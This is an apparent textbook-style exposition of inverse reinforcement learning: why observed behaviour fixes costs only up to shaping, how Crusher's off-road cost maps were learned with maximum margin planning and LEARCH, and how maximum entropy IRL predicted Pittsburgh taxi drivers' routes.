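Where we can observe the expert's choices, they show only which action is best, not by how much. On the three roads, with a weight of w on minutes and 1 − w on danger, the cost is 3 + 7w for A, 1 + 13w for B and 20w for C. B has the lowest cost whenever w is between 1/7 and 1/3. The driver accepts 4 extra minutes to avoid the 2 extra points of danger on A, so avoiding a point is worth at least 2 minutes. The driver refuses 6 extra minutes to avoid the last point, so avoiding it is worth at most 6. Observing the same choice every morning for a year would not narrow this range.

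### Why the game does not settle the matter

The game cannot narrow the range of weights, because every cost function gives a gap of zero once the learner also takes B. The weights then stay where they are, which was (0.3, 0.7) in the three-round example. If the cost player had started from (0.2, 0.8), the learner would have taken B at once and the weights would never have moved. An equilibrium requires weights that make B the learner's best reply, but every w from 1/7 to 1/3 does this. Methods that return a single cost function therefore need a further rule, such as the largest margin over other behaviour or the highest entropy.

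### The identification theorem

An expert whose choices vary gives away more. Suppose the expert minimises the expected total cost minus λ times the entropy of its choices, so that it accepts some extra cost for variety. Such an expert is called entropy-regularised. Its policy is

π(a | s) = exp( ( V(s) − Q(s, a) ) / λ ),

where Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E( V(s′) ). The number V(s) makes the probabilities in state s add up to 1, and is a smoothed version of the lowest Q-value there. Cheaper actions are more likely, and the frequencies show how much cheaper. If λ is 1 and the expert takes the track on 73% of its trips and the meadow on 27%, the meadow's Q-value is higher by log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1.

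*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for fixed dynamics, discount factor and λ, two cost functions give such an expert the same policy if and only if one is a shaped version of the other.

The proof is short. Shaping by Φ adds Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s. V(s) rises by the same amount, so the probabilities stay as they were. For the other direction, take logarithms in the formula for the policy and replace Q by its definition. The result is

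c(s, a) = V(s) − γ E( V(s′) ) − λ log π(a | s).

The observed policy fixes the last term, so two costs with the same policy can differ only in V, and that difference has exactly the form of shaping. Any function V is consistent with the policy, so observing the policy gives no information about V.

Counting gives the same answer. The farm has five costs, one for each action. The expert's probabilities give one free number at the gate, one in the meadow, and none at the bend, where there is only one action. That leaves three unknowns, one for each state.

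Economists had this result earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar on dynamic discrete choice, a family of models in which a person's choices vary because of random shocks the researcher cannot see. Kang proves that if the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, these models predict the same choices as the entropy-regularised one.

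The theorem assumes that the observer knows λ, since otherwise the scale of the costs again cannot be determined. It also assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. An entropy-regularised expert eventually tries every action, so it reaches every state reachable from its starting point. The costs in all other states remain arbitrary.

### When the ambiguity does harm

As long as the farm stays the same, shaping changes the total cost of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the gap between learner and expert is the same under the true and shaped costs. Rescaling the costs multiplies the gap but does not change which policy is best. A learner who only has to imitate the expert on the same farm can therefore use any of these cost functions.

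Suppose the farmer opens a fence, so that driving over the grass from the meadow leads straight to the barn instead of to the bend. The action still costs 2, and the whole trip through the meadow now costs 4. A robot with the prepaid costs assigns that action a cost of 5, because the figure includes a stretch of gravel the robot will no longer drive. It therefore calculates a cost of 7 for the meadow route and takes the track, at a true cost of 6 instead of 4.

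The error comes from attaching the extra 3, a later cost counted in advance, to the action rather than to arriving at the bend. If it were attached to arriving there, the robot could leave it out when the action led elsewhere. The robot could not learn this from the demonstrations, because in them the action always led to the bend.

Setting V to zero gives the extreme case, in which the cost is −λ log π(a | s). This cost is high for actions the expert rarely took, and it contains nothing except the expert's old policy. Because the formula does not involve the dynamics, an entropy-regularised learner that plans with it will reproduce that policy in every environment, just as behavioural cloning would.

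Cao and colleagues compare the problem to a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules depend on the conditions they face, so a model fitted to past decisions can fail when a government changes its policy. Predicting behaviour under the new policy requires knowing the costs people are minimising.

### Supplying a cost that is already known

If one number per state is missing, an observer can supply it. Magnac and Thesmar assume that the cost of one action is known in every state. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance, which Kang uses as an example, that action is replacing the engine, and the model includes the price of a new one.

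Call the known action a₀. The formula for the cost, rearranged, gives

V(s) = c(s, a₀) + λ log π(a₀ | s) + γ E( V(s′) ),

where s′ is the state that follows a₀. Everything here is known except V. There is one equation for each state, and with a discount factor below 1 the equations have only one solution. Once V is known, the cost of every other action follows. On the farm, knowing that the last stretch of gravel costs 3 fixes V at the bend as 3, which immediately rules out the prepaid costs.

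This works well for engines, which have list prices. But researchers often set the cost of the chosen action to zero by convention, and Kang calls this a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true while the dynamics stay fixed. If the action's real cost varies between states, however, setting it to zero everywhere selects a shaped version of the true cost function, which may give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

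### Restricting the class of costs

Another remedy is to restrict the allowed costs so that shaping cannot turn one into another. This works for the three roads. If the driver were entropy-regularised and took each road with a known frequency, the frequencies would give the cost differences between A and B and between C and B. These two equations have one solution for the two weights.

Requiring a single cost for each type of ground only partly solves the problem on the farm. It excludes the prepaid costs, which assign 6 to one stretch of gravel and 0 to the other. But it allows the lowered costs of 1 for gravel, 1 for grass and 2.5 for mud, which lead to the wrong choice when the tree falls across the track. The four stretches of gravel on the detour then cost 4 and the mud route costs 6, so the robot takes the detour. Even demonstrations from an expert whose choices vary would not have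 revealed the error, because the lowered and true costs give the same policy on the original farm.

For costs that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe which changes to the weights cannot be detected from behaviour, and show that these changes do not depend on the true weights. In the farm example, the undetectable change is to shift the weights on gravel, grass and mud in the proportions 2 : 1 : 1.5, which changes the cost of every route from the gate by the same amount on average. A designer can check for such changes before anyone records a demonstration.

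Many methods let the cost depend only on the state. According to Kang, this restriction identifies the cost up to a constant only if every non-constant shaping term would make the cost depend on the action. This condition depends on the dynamics and can fail, as in Cao and colleagues' example of a system that moves through groups of states in a fixed cycle. For instance, if a robot alternates between a day room and a night room whatever it does, raising every cost in the day room and lowering every cost in the night room by a matching amount does not change its choices.

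Kang also examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's and is designed to split the classifier's score into a transferable reward and a shaping term. The split is correct only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover robots that slip in mud, because their dynamics are not deterministic.

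### Watching the expert in more than one setting

The ambiguity becomes harmful when the dynamics change, but observing the expert under the changed dynamics can remove it. For example, one trip by the expert through the meadow after the fence was opened would have ruled out the prepaid costs.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two entropy-regularised experts with the same costs but different dynamics or discount factors. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the shared cost function that includes an unknown V specific to that expert. Equating the two formulas gives one linear equation per state-action pair, with only two unknowns per state. If the dynamics or discount factors differ enough for these equations to determine one V up to a constant, the equations also determine the cost up to a constant. If they differ only slightly, the equations may meet this condition but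 still be useless in practice, because they magnify small errors in the estimated policies. This fits the experiments by Villin and colleagues, in which costs transferred best when the learner chose where the expert would demonstrate.

A deadline can have the same effect as a second environment. Just before the deadline, the expert's choices mostly reflect immediate costs because little time remains, while earlier choices also reflect later costs. Cao and colleagues show that the expert's changing policy determines the costs up to a constant if the costs do not change over time, the cost at the end is known, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

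Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study Kalman's kind of system with a deadline and several controls. They find that, given the costs on the state, the cost of using each control can be determined from the controller if and only if no fixed combination of the controls stays at zero throughout the task. Two motors that drive the same shaft fail this condition because some combination of their efforts has no effect on the shaft. An optimal controller never uses that combination, so its cost cannot be determined from a recording of any length.

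The observer's own actions may also affect the behaviour it observes. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers rangers who commit to a patrol plan and a poacher who responds to it. Suppose the rangers guard a site half the time. A poacher who gains 4 when the site is unguarded and 2 when it is guarded has an expected gain of 3, as does one who gains 6 when it is unguarded and nothing when it is guarded. The two behave identically until the rangers start guarding the site every day, which deters only the second.

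Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no algorithm can reliably bring the rangers' loss below a fixed level by watching responses to a single plan, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm instead chooses plans whose responses will be informative. The loss then shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of interactions, and they show that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on that rate in the hardest games. Using this approach elsewhere requires an observer who can change the expert's situation, which a company cannot do with driving data it has already recorded.

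### Estimating one cost, or keeping them all

When the data do determine the weights, a moderate number of demonstrations is enough to learn them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error of the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrated trajectories, so four times as many trajectories halve the error. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true cost is in the assumed class, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

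Their error measure gives little importance to differences in combinations of cost weights that hardly affect behaviour on the demonstrated task, and ignores those with no effect. This is sensible for imitation, but it can understate the error for transfer, since a weight that hardly mattered on the old farm may decide the route on the new one.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, accept that a family of rewards fits the data and use a least-squares rule to select one. Their method first estimates the expert's policy, much as behavioural cloning does, and then computes the selected reward from it. They prove error bounds for data from one long run of behaviour, in which successive observations depend on each other. The rule gives the estimate a definite target, but they make clear that it does not remove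 the ambiguity. It also does not ensure that the selected reward is the right one for new dynamics.

The alternative, which Kalman proposed, is to keep every cost that fits the behaviour. These costs are called the feasible set, and a planner can check which decisions are the same under all of them. For the driver who takes B, the feasible set is the range from 2 to 6 minutes per point of danger. Suppose a new road takes 12 minutes with a danger score of 1.2. It saves 2 minutes over B for an extra 0.2 points, which is 10 minutes per point, so the driver should prefer it under every feasible cost. A road that takes 18 minutes with no danger adds 4 minutes to avoid one point. Some feasible costs favour this road and others favour B, so the planner has a reason to ask the driver before choosing. If the driver prefers the 18-minute road, a point of danger is worth between 4 and 6 minutes, and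 if not, between 2 and 4.

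## The Crusher off-road vehicle and learning a planner's costs

Most planners need a single cost for each patch of ground, so a robot that learns from demonstrations has to choose one cost function from the many that fit them. In the late 2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked on this problem with Crusher, an off-road vehicle funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Crusher could cross steep slopes, ditches, boulders and dense vegetation without a driver. Its team first set the costs by hand, then learned them from demonstrations and compared the two approaches.

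### Why the costs took years to tune

*Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes Crusher's task as travelling safely between waypoints 0.2 to 2 km apart in the least time. The vehicle's perception system produced costs only out to 60 metres, so Crusher also used a map prepared in advance from satellite images and aerial laser scans. Software merged the costs from both sources into one map. A global planner used the merged map to find a path to the next waypoint, and a local planner used that path to choose short manoeuvres that the vehicle could perform.

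*Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) explains why the costs were so hard to set. Labelling ground as passable or impassable made a robot either too bold or too timid, so the engineers had to decide, for example, how far Crusher should drive through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch. Each patch of ground had dozens of features, many with no obvious relation to cost. A bluish patch, for instance, might be more dangerous or less. To test a change to the costs, an engineer had to drive the vehicle, simulate it or replay logged data.

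Over more than three years, the team changed the structure of the onboard cost function 145 times and its parameters more than 300 times, according to its version-control logs. Silver and colleagues estimated the total effort at hundreds of hours or more.

### Choosing the largest margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, proposed a rule for choosing among the cost functions that fit. The expert's path must cost less than every other path, by a margin that grows with how different the other path is. A loss L(ξ) measures the difference between a path ξ and the expert's path ξᴱ. In the simplest version, it counts the places on ξ that the expert did not visit. If f(ξ) stands for the feature totals along a path, the method looks for the smallest weights w, measured by their length, that satisfy

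w · f(ξ) − w · f(ξᴱ) ≥ L(ξ) for every other path ξ.

Zero weights fail this test because they give no margin. The method uses the smallest weights that pass, because scaling up any weights that favour the expert could produce a margin of any size.

Suppose the margin is fixed at 1 for both A and C in the three-road example. With a weight of m on minutes and d on danger, the conditions are 2d − 4m ≥ 1 for A and 6m − d ≥ 1 for C. The smallest weights that satisfy both are m = 3/8 and d = 5/4, which give B a cost of 6.5 and the other two roads 7.5 each. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 3/13 on minutes and 10/13 on danger, the same weights that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reached in its last round.

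A point of danger is then worth 3⅓ minutes, within the 2 to 6 minutes that the driver's choice allows. But the rule selects this value by convention, because the value depends on the margins the designer chooses. If the designer decided that C differs from B twice as much as A does, and doubled C's margin, a point of danger would be worth 2.8 minutes.

A map contains far too many paths to check one by one, but if the condition holds for the path with the lowest cost minus loss, it holds for all of them. An ordinary planner can find that path if the algorithm first subtracts the loss from the cost of each place on the map. This lowers the cost of the wrong paths during training, so the expert's path has to beat them by a margin.

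Human demonstrations rarely satisfy every condition exactly. The method therefore allows violations at a price and minimises

cost of the expert's path − lowest (cost − loss) of any path + (λ/2) ‖w‖²,

where λ sets how strongly it prefers small weights. (If no weights make the demonstrations nearly optimal, the method can break down.) Each update adds a small multiple of f(plan) − f(ξᴱ) − λw to the weights. This is the cost player's update from the road game, with the handicap in the planning step and a pull towards zero.

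Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on satellite images. It learned costs from one example path that kept to a road, and the planner then followed roads in a different part of the image. When the example path stayed among trees instead, the learned costs kept the planner under cover. They also trained a classifier to predict the expert's next step, using data from a laser scanner on a helicopter. Its predictions were correct about 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths matched the expert's poorly.

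### LEARCH, step by step

A weighted sum of features works badly if the features are crude. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended the method by having it learn new features. A simpler algorithm called LEARCH, for "learning to search", later replaced that version. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, describe a loop with five steps:

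1. Compute the cost of every place on the map, subtract the loss, and plan the cheapest path.
2. Compare the plan with the expert's path. Label the features of places that only the plan visits +1, because their cost should rise, and those of places that only the expert visits −1, because their cost should fall. Places that both visit cancel out.
3. Fit a regressor, a model that predicts a number from features, to these labels.
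4. Add a small multiple of the regressor's output to the logarithm of the cost function.
5. Repeat.

The regressor applies a correction made in one place to similar ground elsewhere. Working with the logarithm of the cost keeps every cost above zero, which many planners require. It also lets costs span a wide range, so a boulder can cost hundreds of times as much as bare earth.

For example, suppose the direct route to a waypoint crosses 4 cells of brush, while the expert goes around it over 7 cells of dirt. Every cell starts with a cost of 1. The regressor returns +1 for brush and −1 for dirt, and each round adds 0.2 times the regressor's output to the log cost. Without the loss, the rounds go as follows.

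| Round | Cost of a brush cell | Cost of a dirt cell | Direct route | Expert's route | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Brush |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 4.9 | 5.7 | Brush |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 6.0 | 4.7 | Dirt |

In round 3 the plan matches the expert's path, so no correction is needed. With a loss of 0.5 for each brush cell, however, the direct route would still have the lower cost in round 3, at 4.0 compared with 4.7. The algorithm would need one more update, after which the true costs would be 7.3 for the direct route and 3.8 for the expert's.

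Each pass through the loop is a round of the game between a cost function and a policy. The planner is the learner and replans fully each round, and steps 2 to 4 are the cost player's move. Without the loss, the learner's cost minus the expert's is −3.0 in round 1, −0.8 in round 2 and zero in round 3. The game's general guarantee applies to a random mix of the policies from all rounds, but a vehicle needs one map and one plan. Ratliff and colleagues showed in 2006 that, with linear costs, the weights themselves converge to the minimum of the objective if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. LEARCH also keeps only its final cost function, but that proof does not cover nonlinear regressors.

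### Demonstrations that no cost explains

People often take slightly longer routes than necessary, which can mislead the algorithm. Suppose an expert crosses 12 cells of uniform grass where 10 would do. The longer path has a higher total cost for any positive cost of grass, but the expert's two extra cells lower the cost of grass in every round. Silver and colleagues corrected this by giving equal total weight to the cells where the cost should rise and the cells where it should fall, so that the corrections cancel when both paths cross the same terrain.

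They also treated each demonstration as a corridor, and let the algorithm use the lowest-cost path within it as the example. Otherwise, an operator who passed a little too close to a tree would teach the robot to assign trees a low cost. In one illustration, the corridor tripled the learned cost of trees. On held-out demonstrations, narrow corridors improved the match with the expert, but wide ones removed useful detail.

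Onboard sensors add a difficulty because the map changes as the vehicle moves. Silver and colleagues split each drive into moments and treated each one as a separate example of what to plan given what the sensors had seen so far. At some moments, however, the sensors have not yet seen the reason for the expert's later path. For example, an operator may drive straight towards a dead end and turn away only when it comes into view. The team therefore removed moments that fit poorly even with a more flexible cost function than the one they intended to use. Removing about 10% of the moments from one drive slightly improved the results on other drives.

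### Learned and hand-tuned maps

For the map prepared in advance, an expert drew example paths on satellite images, which took 12 minutes in a timed test on a 2 km² site. The hand-built alternative took 40 minutes of labelling to train a terrain classifier and 20 minutes of tuning the terrain types' costs. The team then measured how far each map's planned paths strayed from held-out expert paths, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned map scored 0.43 and the hand-tuned map 0.56. With only the classifier's five terrain types as input, LEARCH scored 0.52. Less than a third of the improvement therefore came from better costs for the terrain types, and the rest came from using the original features.

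The team also drove two courses with each map, and drove one of those courses with no prior map. The onboard cost function, still hand-tuned at the time, scored the ground that Crusher covered.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
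| Course 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Course 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2% to 3% further but incurred 23% less cost on the first course and 15% less on the second. Engineers had built the scoring by hand, so it did not favour the learned maps. But Crusher drove each course only once per map, and the statistical tests treated the legs between waypoints as independent trials. The maps' routine use is stronger evidence that they were usable. They became the team's default in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher drove more than 600 km with them in tests monitored by the programme's sponsor.

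### Three kilometres of driving against three years of tuning

To train the onboard cost function, operators drove Crusher by remote control between waypoints. The final training set covered about 3 km and took a few hours of human time, spread over several months and three operators. This was enough because each moment of driving gives many examples of ground the expert chose or avoided. Silver and colleagues report that the 3 km contained hundreds of thousands of examples of places to drive and millions of places to avoid.

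The researchers compared the hand-tuned cost function with three learned ones, running 295 trials between waypoints for each. The trials covered more than 150 km in total.

| Onboard cost function | Speed (m/s) | Turning rate (°/s) | Motor current (A) | Safety stops per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 6.56 | 7.53 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 4.96 | 7.11 | 0.054 |
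| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 5.93 | 7.35 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted examples | 3.39 | 5.08 | 7.02 | 0.030 |

The costs learned with the global planner doubled the rate of safety stops. That planner does not model the vehicle's turning limits, so a modest cost is enough to bend its path around an obstacle. The local planner turns only when the costs are higher. Learned costs therefore depend partly on the planner used in training, which limits how well they transfer to other systems.

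Before learning, the last version in the table replaced each stretch of the expert's driving with the most suitable manoeuvre available to the local planner. With the resulting costs, Crusher drove faster, turned less and drew less current than with the hand-tuned costs, and the rate of safety stops did not differ significantly.

The trials show that a few hours of demonstration could produce a cost function good enough to replace one that had taken years to tune, but they don't establish that it was equally safe. The rates amount to about 8 stops with the hand-tuned costs and 9 with the best learned ones, too few to rule out a substantial difference. The other measures are hard to interpret on their own, since the version that stopped twice as often also drove faster and turned less than the hand-tuned one. The systems' total costs weren't comparable, because each system had its own cost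 function.

Learning from demonstrations saved labour, but the saving is hard to state as a ratio because the hours of tuning cover years in which the team was still developing the vehicle, and the hours of demonstration leave out the work of inventing the learning method and designing the features. The saving is clearest when the perception software changed later. The team had recorded raw sensor data during the demonstrations, so they could reprocess the same drives and learn new costs without anyone driving again.

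### Footsteps for a walking robot

Researchers applied the same approach to LittleDog, a small four-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics. To walk over rocks, the robot needs a sequence of footholds. In *Learning to Search*, the cost of a foothold depends on features such as the shape of the terrain under the foot, how far the robot must stretch to reach the foothold, and the size of the triangle formed by the supporting feet. A human expert demonstrates footsteps, and LEARCH adjusts the costs until the expert's next foothold has a lower cost than the alternatives. *Learning to Search* uses these costs to choose one step at a time, and *An Invitation to Imitation* describes a later system that learned costs for planning whole sequences of steps. Several other research groups adopted similar techniques.

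### Off-road driving since Crusher

Recent systems still learn off-road costs from human driving, but not all keep a planner in the training loop. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) does, using a version of the A* path-planning algorithm that lets errors in the planned path adjust the cost map directly. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) describes a planner that learns driving preferences from as little as 5 to 10 minutes of demonstration.

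Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, train without a planner. They collected 1,130 km of GPS tracks from a public database, along with satellite images and aerial laser scans of the same areas. The tracks come from unknown vehicles, so an algorithm could not recover a single driver's costs from them. Their neural network treats ground that someone drove over as passable and all other ground as unknown.

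This gives up useful evidence. LEARCH uses the plan to find ground that the planner would cross but the expert avoided, and raises its cost. The tracks alone don't show which ground is dangerous, so the 2026 system also trains on hand-written formulas that mark steep slopes and sudden drops as hard to cross.

The researchers tested several maps on 356 human-driven paths, averaging 412 metres, in areas not used for training. For each map, a planner proposed four routes, and only the route closest to the human's path counted. The distance in the table is roughly the widest separation between the two paths as both are followed from start to finish.

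| Cost map | Average distance from the human's path (m) |
|---|---|
| Height of the ground only | 108.4 |
| Trailblazer | 91.6 |
| Satellite image labelled by a vision-language model | 77.5 |
| Hand-designed, tuned separately for each site | 68.4 |
| Learned from GPS tracks | 61.3 |

The new map's routes came closest to the human's, even though the hand-designed map was tuned separately for each site. The best weights for the hand-designed map differed so much between sites that no single setting worked everywhere. Trailblazer did worse than the hand-designed map, so learning from demonstrations does not always beat careful tuning. Even the best map's routes were still far from the human's, though there are often several good routes off-road.

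In field trials at two new sites, a robot with the learned map needed 2 human interventions on four routes, compared with 14 when it relied on its local planner alone. Its paths were on average 5.5% longer than a human operator's with the map and 13.9% longer without it. The robot did not drive the routes with a hand-tuned map, so these trials measure only the value of having a long-range map.

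## Drivers' routes from Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

Crusher learned from a handful of operators, and its designers could compensate for small inconsistencies in their driving. Drivers in a city are less consistent because they know different things about the traffic, have different priorities and sometimes miss a turn. Suppose that, over many mornings, drivers take road B on 80% of trips, road A on 15% and road C on 5%. As with the driver who took A on Monday and C on Tuesday, only weights of zero would make all three routes optimal.

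In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues dropped the requirement that every demonstration be optimal. Their model gives every route a nonzero probability, which falls as the route's cost rises.

### The most random distribution that fits

Like Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues require the learner to match the drivers' feature averages, which are 13.7 minutes and a danger of 1.25 in this example. On a real map, many distributions over routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy,

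H(p) = − Σ p(ξ) log p(ξ),

where p(ξ) is the probability of route ξ. Entropy is zero when one route is certain and highest when all routes are equally likely. Any other distribution with the same averages would favour some routes for reasons that the averages do not support.

The problem is to maximise H(p) subject to

Σ p(ξ) f(ξ) = f̃ and Σ p(ξ) = 1,

where f(ξ) holds the feature totals of a route and f̃ holds the drivers' averages. Give each feature a Lagrange multiplier, collect these multipliers in w, and let ν be the multiplier for the second constraint. Setting the derivative for each p(ξ) to zero gives

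−log p(ξ) − 1 − w · f(ξ) − ν = 0,

and therefore

p(ξ) = exp( −w · f(ξ) ) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp( −w · f(ξ) ) over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers w are cost weights, so a route's cost is w · f(ξ). Each extra unit of cost divides the route's probability by about 2.7.

Swamy and colleagues point out that this is the game between a cost function and a policy with an entropy term added:

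min over p, max over w, of w · ( E(f) − f̃ ) − H(p).

Here E(f) holds the learner's feature averages. The first term is the learner's cost minus the drivers' cost, and the second rewards the learner for being random. The learner has to match all the drivers' feature averages, because the weights have no size limit and the cost player could use any mismatch to make the cost difference as large as it liked. For fixed weights, the learner's best reply is the exponential formula above. With that reply substituted, the cost player maximises −w · f̃ − log Z, which is the average log probability of the demonstrated routes, so the best weights are those that make the drivers' routes most likely.

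### Weights for the three roads

With three roads and two averages, only the observed frequencies fit, so entropy has nothing to decide. The formula then turns the frequencies into differences in cost. Road A must cost log(0.80/0.15) = 1.67 more than B, and road C must cost log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 more. With a weight of m on minutes and d on danger, this means

2d − 4m = 1.67 and 6m − d = 2.77.

The solution has weights of about 0.90 for minutes and 2.64 for danger. A point of danger is therefore worth 2.9 minutes, which is within the range of 2 to 6 that we get from a driver who always takes B.

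The frequencies also fix the scale of the weights. Doubling both weights would raise the predicted share of trips on B to 96%, and halving them would lower it to 59%. The scale is relative to the drivers' own variability, not money, so more erratic drivers with the same trade-off between minutes and danger would get smaller weights. Without a penalty on large weights, a driver who took B every morning would get no finite weights, because larger ones would always bring B's predicted share closer to 100%.

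On larger problems, an algorithm finds the weights by repeated small steps. Each step raises the likelihood by moving the weights in the direction of the learner's feature averages minus the drivers'. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), the learner takes A on 72% of trips, B on 26% and C on 2%, for averages of 11.3 minutes and a danger of 2.4. Subtracting the drivers' averages gives (−2.4, +1.2), so the weight on minutes falls and the weight on danger rises. This is the cost player's update from the road game, except that the learner now spreads its trips over all the roads. When each action has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no local peaks lower than its maximum, so suitably small steps approach the best weights from any starting point.

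### Soft value iteration

A city has far too many routes to list, but the learner's averages can be computed from one junction to the next. Soft value iteration works backwards from the destination, where V is zero:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = −log Σ exp( −Q(s, a) )

The sum covers the actions available in state s. Ordinary value iteration would use the lowest Q-value instead. The soft version is always at least as low, and it falls when there are more good ways onward. The probability of each turn is

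π(a | s) = exp( V(s) − Q(s, a) ).

Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves exp( V(start) − cost of the route ), the same distribution as before. A forward pass then follows the policy from the origin, adds up the expected visits to each road segment, and multiplies them by the segment's features.

Suppose three routes to the same destination cost 4 each. One shares no road with the others. The other two share a first stretch that costs 2, then fork into two roads that cost 2 each. At the fork, V is 2 − log 2, or about 1.31, so the shared stretch has a Q-value of 3.31, compared with 4 for the separate route. The learner takes the shared stretch with probability two thirds, and each complete route has probability one third.

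Some earlier models made each turn's probability depend on the lowest remaining cost instead. Both options at the start would then have a Q-value of 4. The separate route would get a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, although all three cost the same. Ziebart and colleagues criticise this "label bias" because it can even make the lowest-cost route less likely than a higher-cost one.

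Counting every route equally causes a different problem when routes overlap. If a new map split road B into two almost identical routes around a small square, the same weights would put 89% of trips on B instead of 80%. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews several corrections that transport researchers use for shared stretches of road.

### Causal entropy

The outcome of turning left at a junction is certain, but the outcomes of many other actions are not. For uncertain outcomes, the 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplies exp(−cost) by the probability of the events along the way. This can treat a lucky outcome as if the driver had chosen it.

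Suppose a level crossing costs 1 if the barrier is open and 9 if it is closed, both equally likely, and a bridge always costs 3. The crossing costs 5 on average, but the approximation gives it a Q-value of −log( ½e⁻¹ + ½e⁻⁹ ), about 1.7, and so predicts that drivers choose the crossing 79% of the time.

Causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the driver's choices:

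E( −log π(a₀ | s₀) − log π(a₁ | s₁) − … )

The only change to soft value iteration is that Q(s, a) becomes c(s, a) + E( V(s′) ), where the expectation averages over possible next states. The crossing then has a Q-value of 5, and the prediction falls to 12%. When outcomes are certain, the two kinds of entropy give the same policy. The causal version is the entropy-regularised expert of the identification theorem with λ = 1, so costs that differ only by potential shaping still can't be told apart unless the features rule out such shaping.

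### How poor demonstrations shrink the costs

The margin method used for Crusher has trouble with demonstrations that no cost function explains. Its planner always returns the best route under the current costs, and a poor demonstration may have more of every feature than that route. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* explains that each update then lowers the costs again. Lower costs do not make the planner's routes any worse, so the updates keep lowering them, and the costs can collapse towards zero.

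Road D, with its unrecorded toll, shows how this happens. No driver takes it, although its 13 minutes and danger score of 0.5 are both below the drivers' averages, so the update lowers both weights whenever the planner picks D. Halving both weights does not change the plan. The weights move back and forth if the planner sometimes switches to A or C, but zero weights are still the best fit without the margin. The margin can keep the weights above zero, but then their size depends on a number the designer chose.

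With an entropy term, lower costs make the learner choose routes more randomly. It takes worse routes more often until its average minutes and danger rise to match the drivers', and then the weights stop shrinking. In this example, they stop at about 0.06 on minutes and 0.05 on danger. The learner then takes A on 29% of trips, B on 25%, C on 19% and D on 27%.

The small weights correctly indicate that minutes and danger explain little of what these drivers do. But the learner is a poor model of them, since they took B on 80% of trips and never took D. The trade-off is also wrong, because a point of danger is now worth only 0.9 minutes. Entropy prevents the collapse but does not make up for the missing toll. It also treats departures from the optimal route as random variation, so it does not fit people who make the same mistake every time.

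### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers matched the records to a map with more than 300,000 road segments and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of the trips because they were too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

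The model described each route with 22 numbers: the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. It used the same weights for every destination, so trips to all parts of the city helped fit a single cost function. To save computation, the researchers fitted the probabilities over a smaller class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible routes.

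They gave each model a trip's start and end and compared its predicted route with the driver's.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Turn-by-turn model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Turn-by-turn model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
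| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

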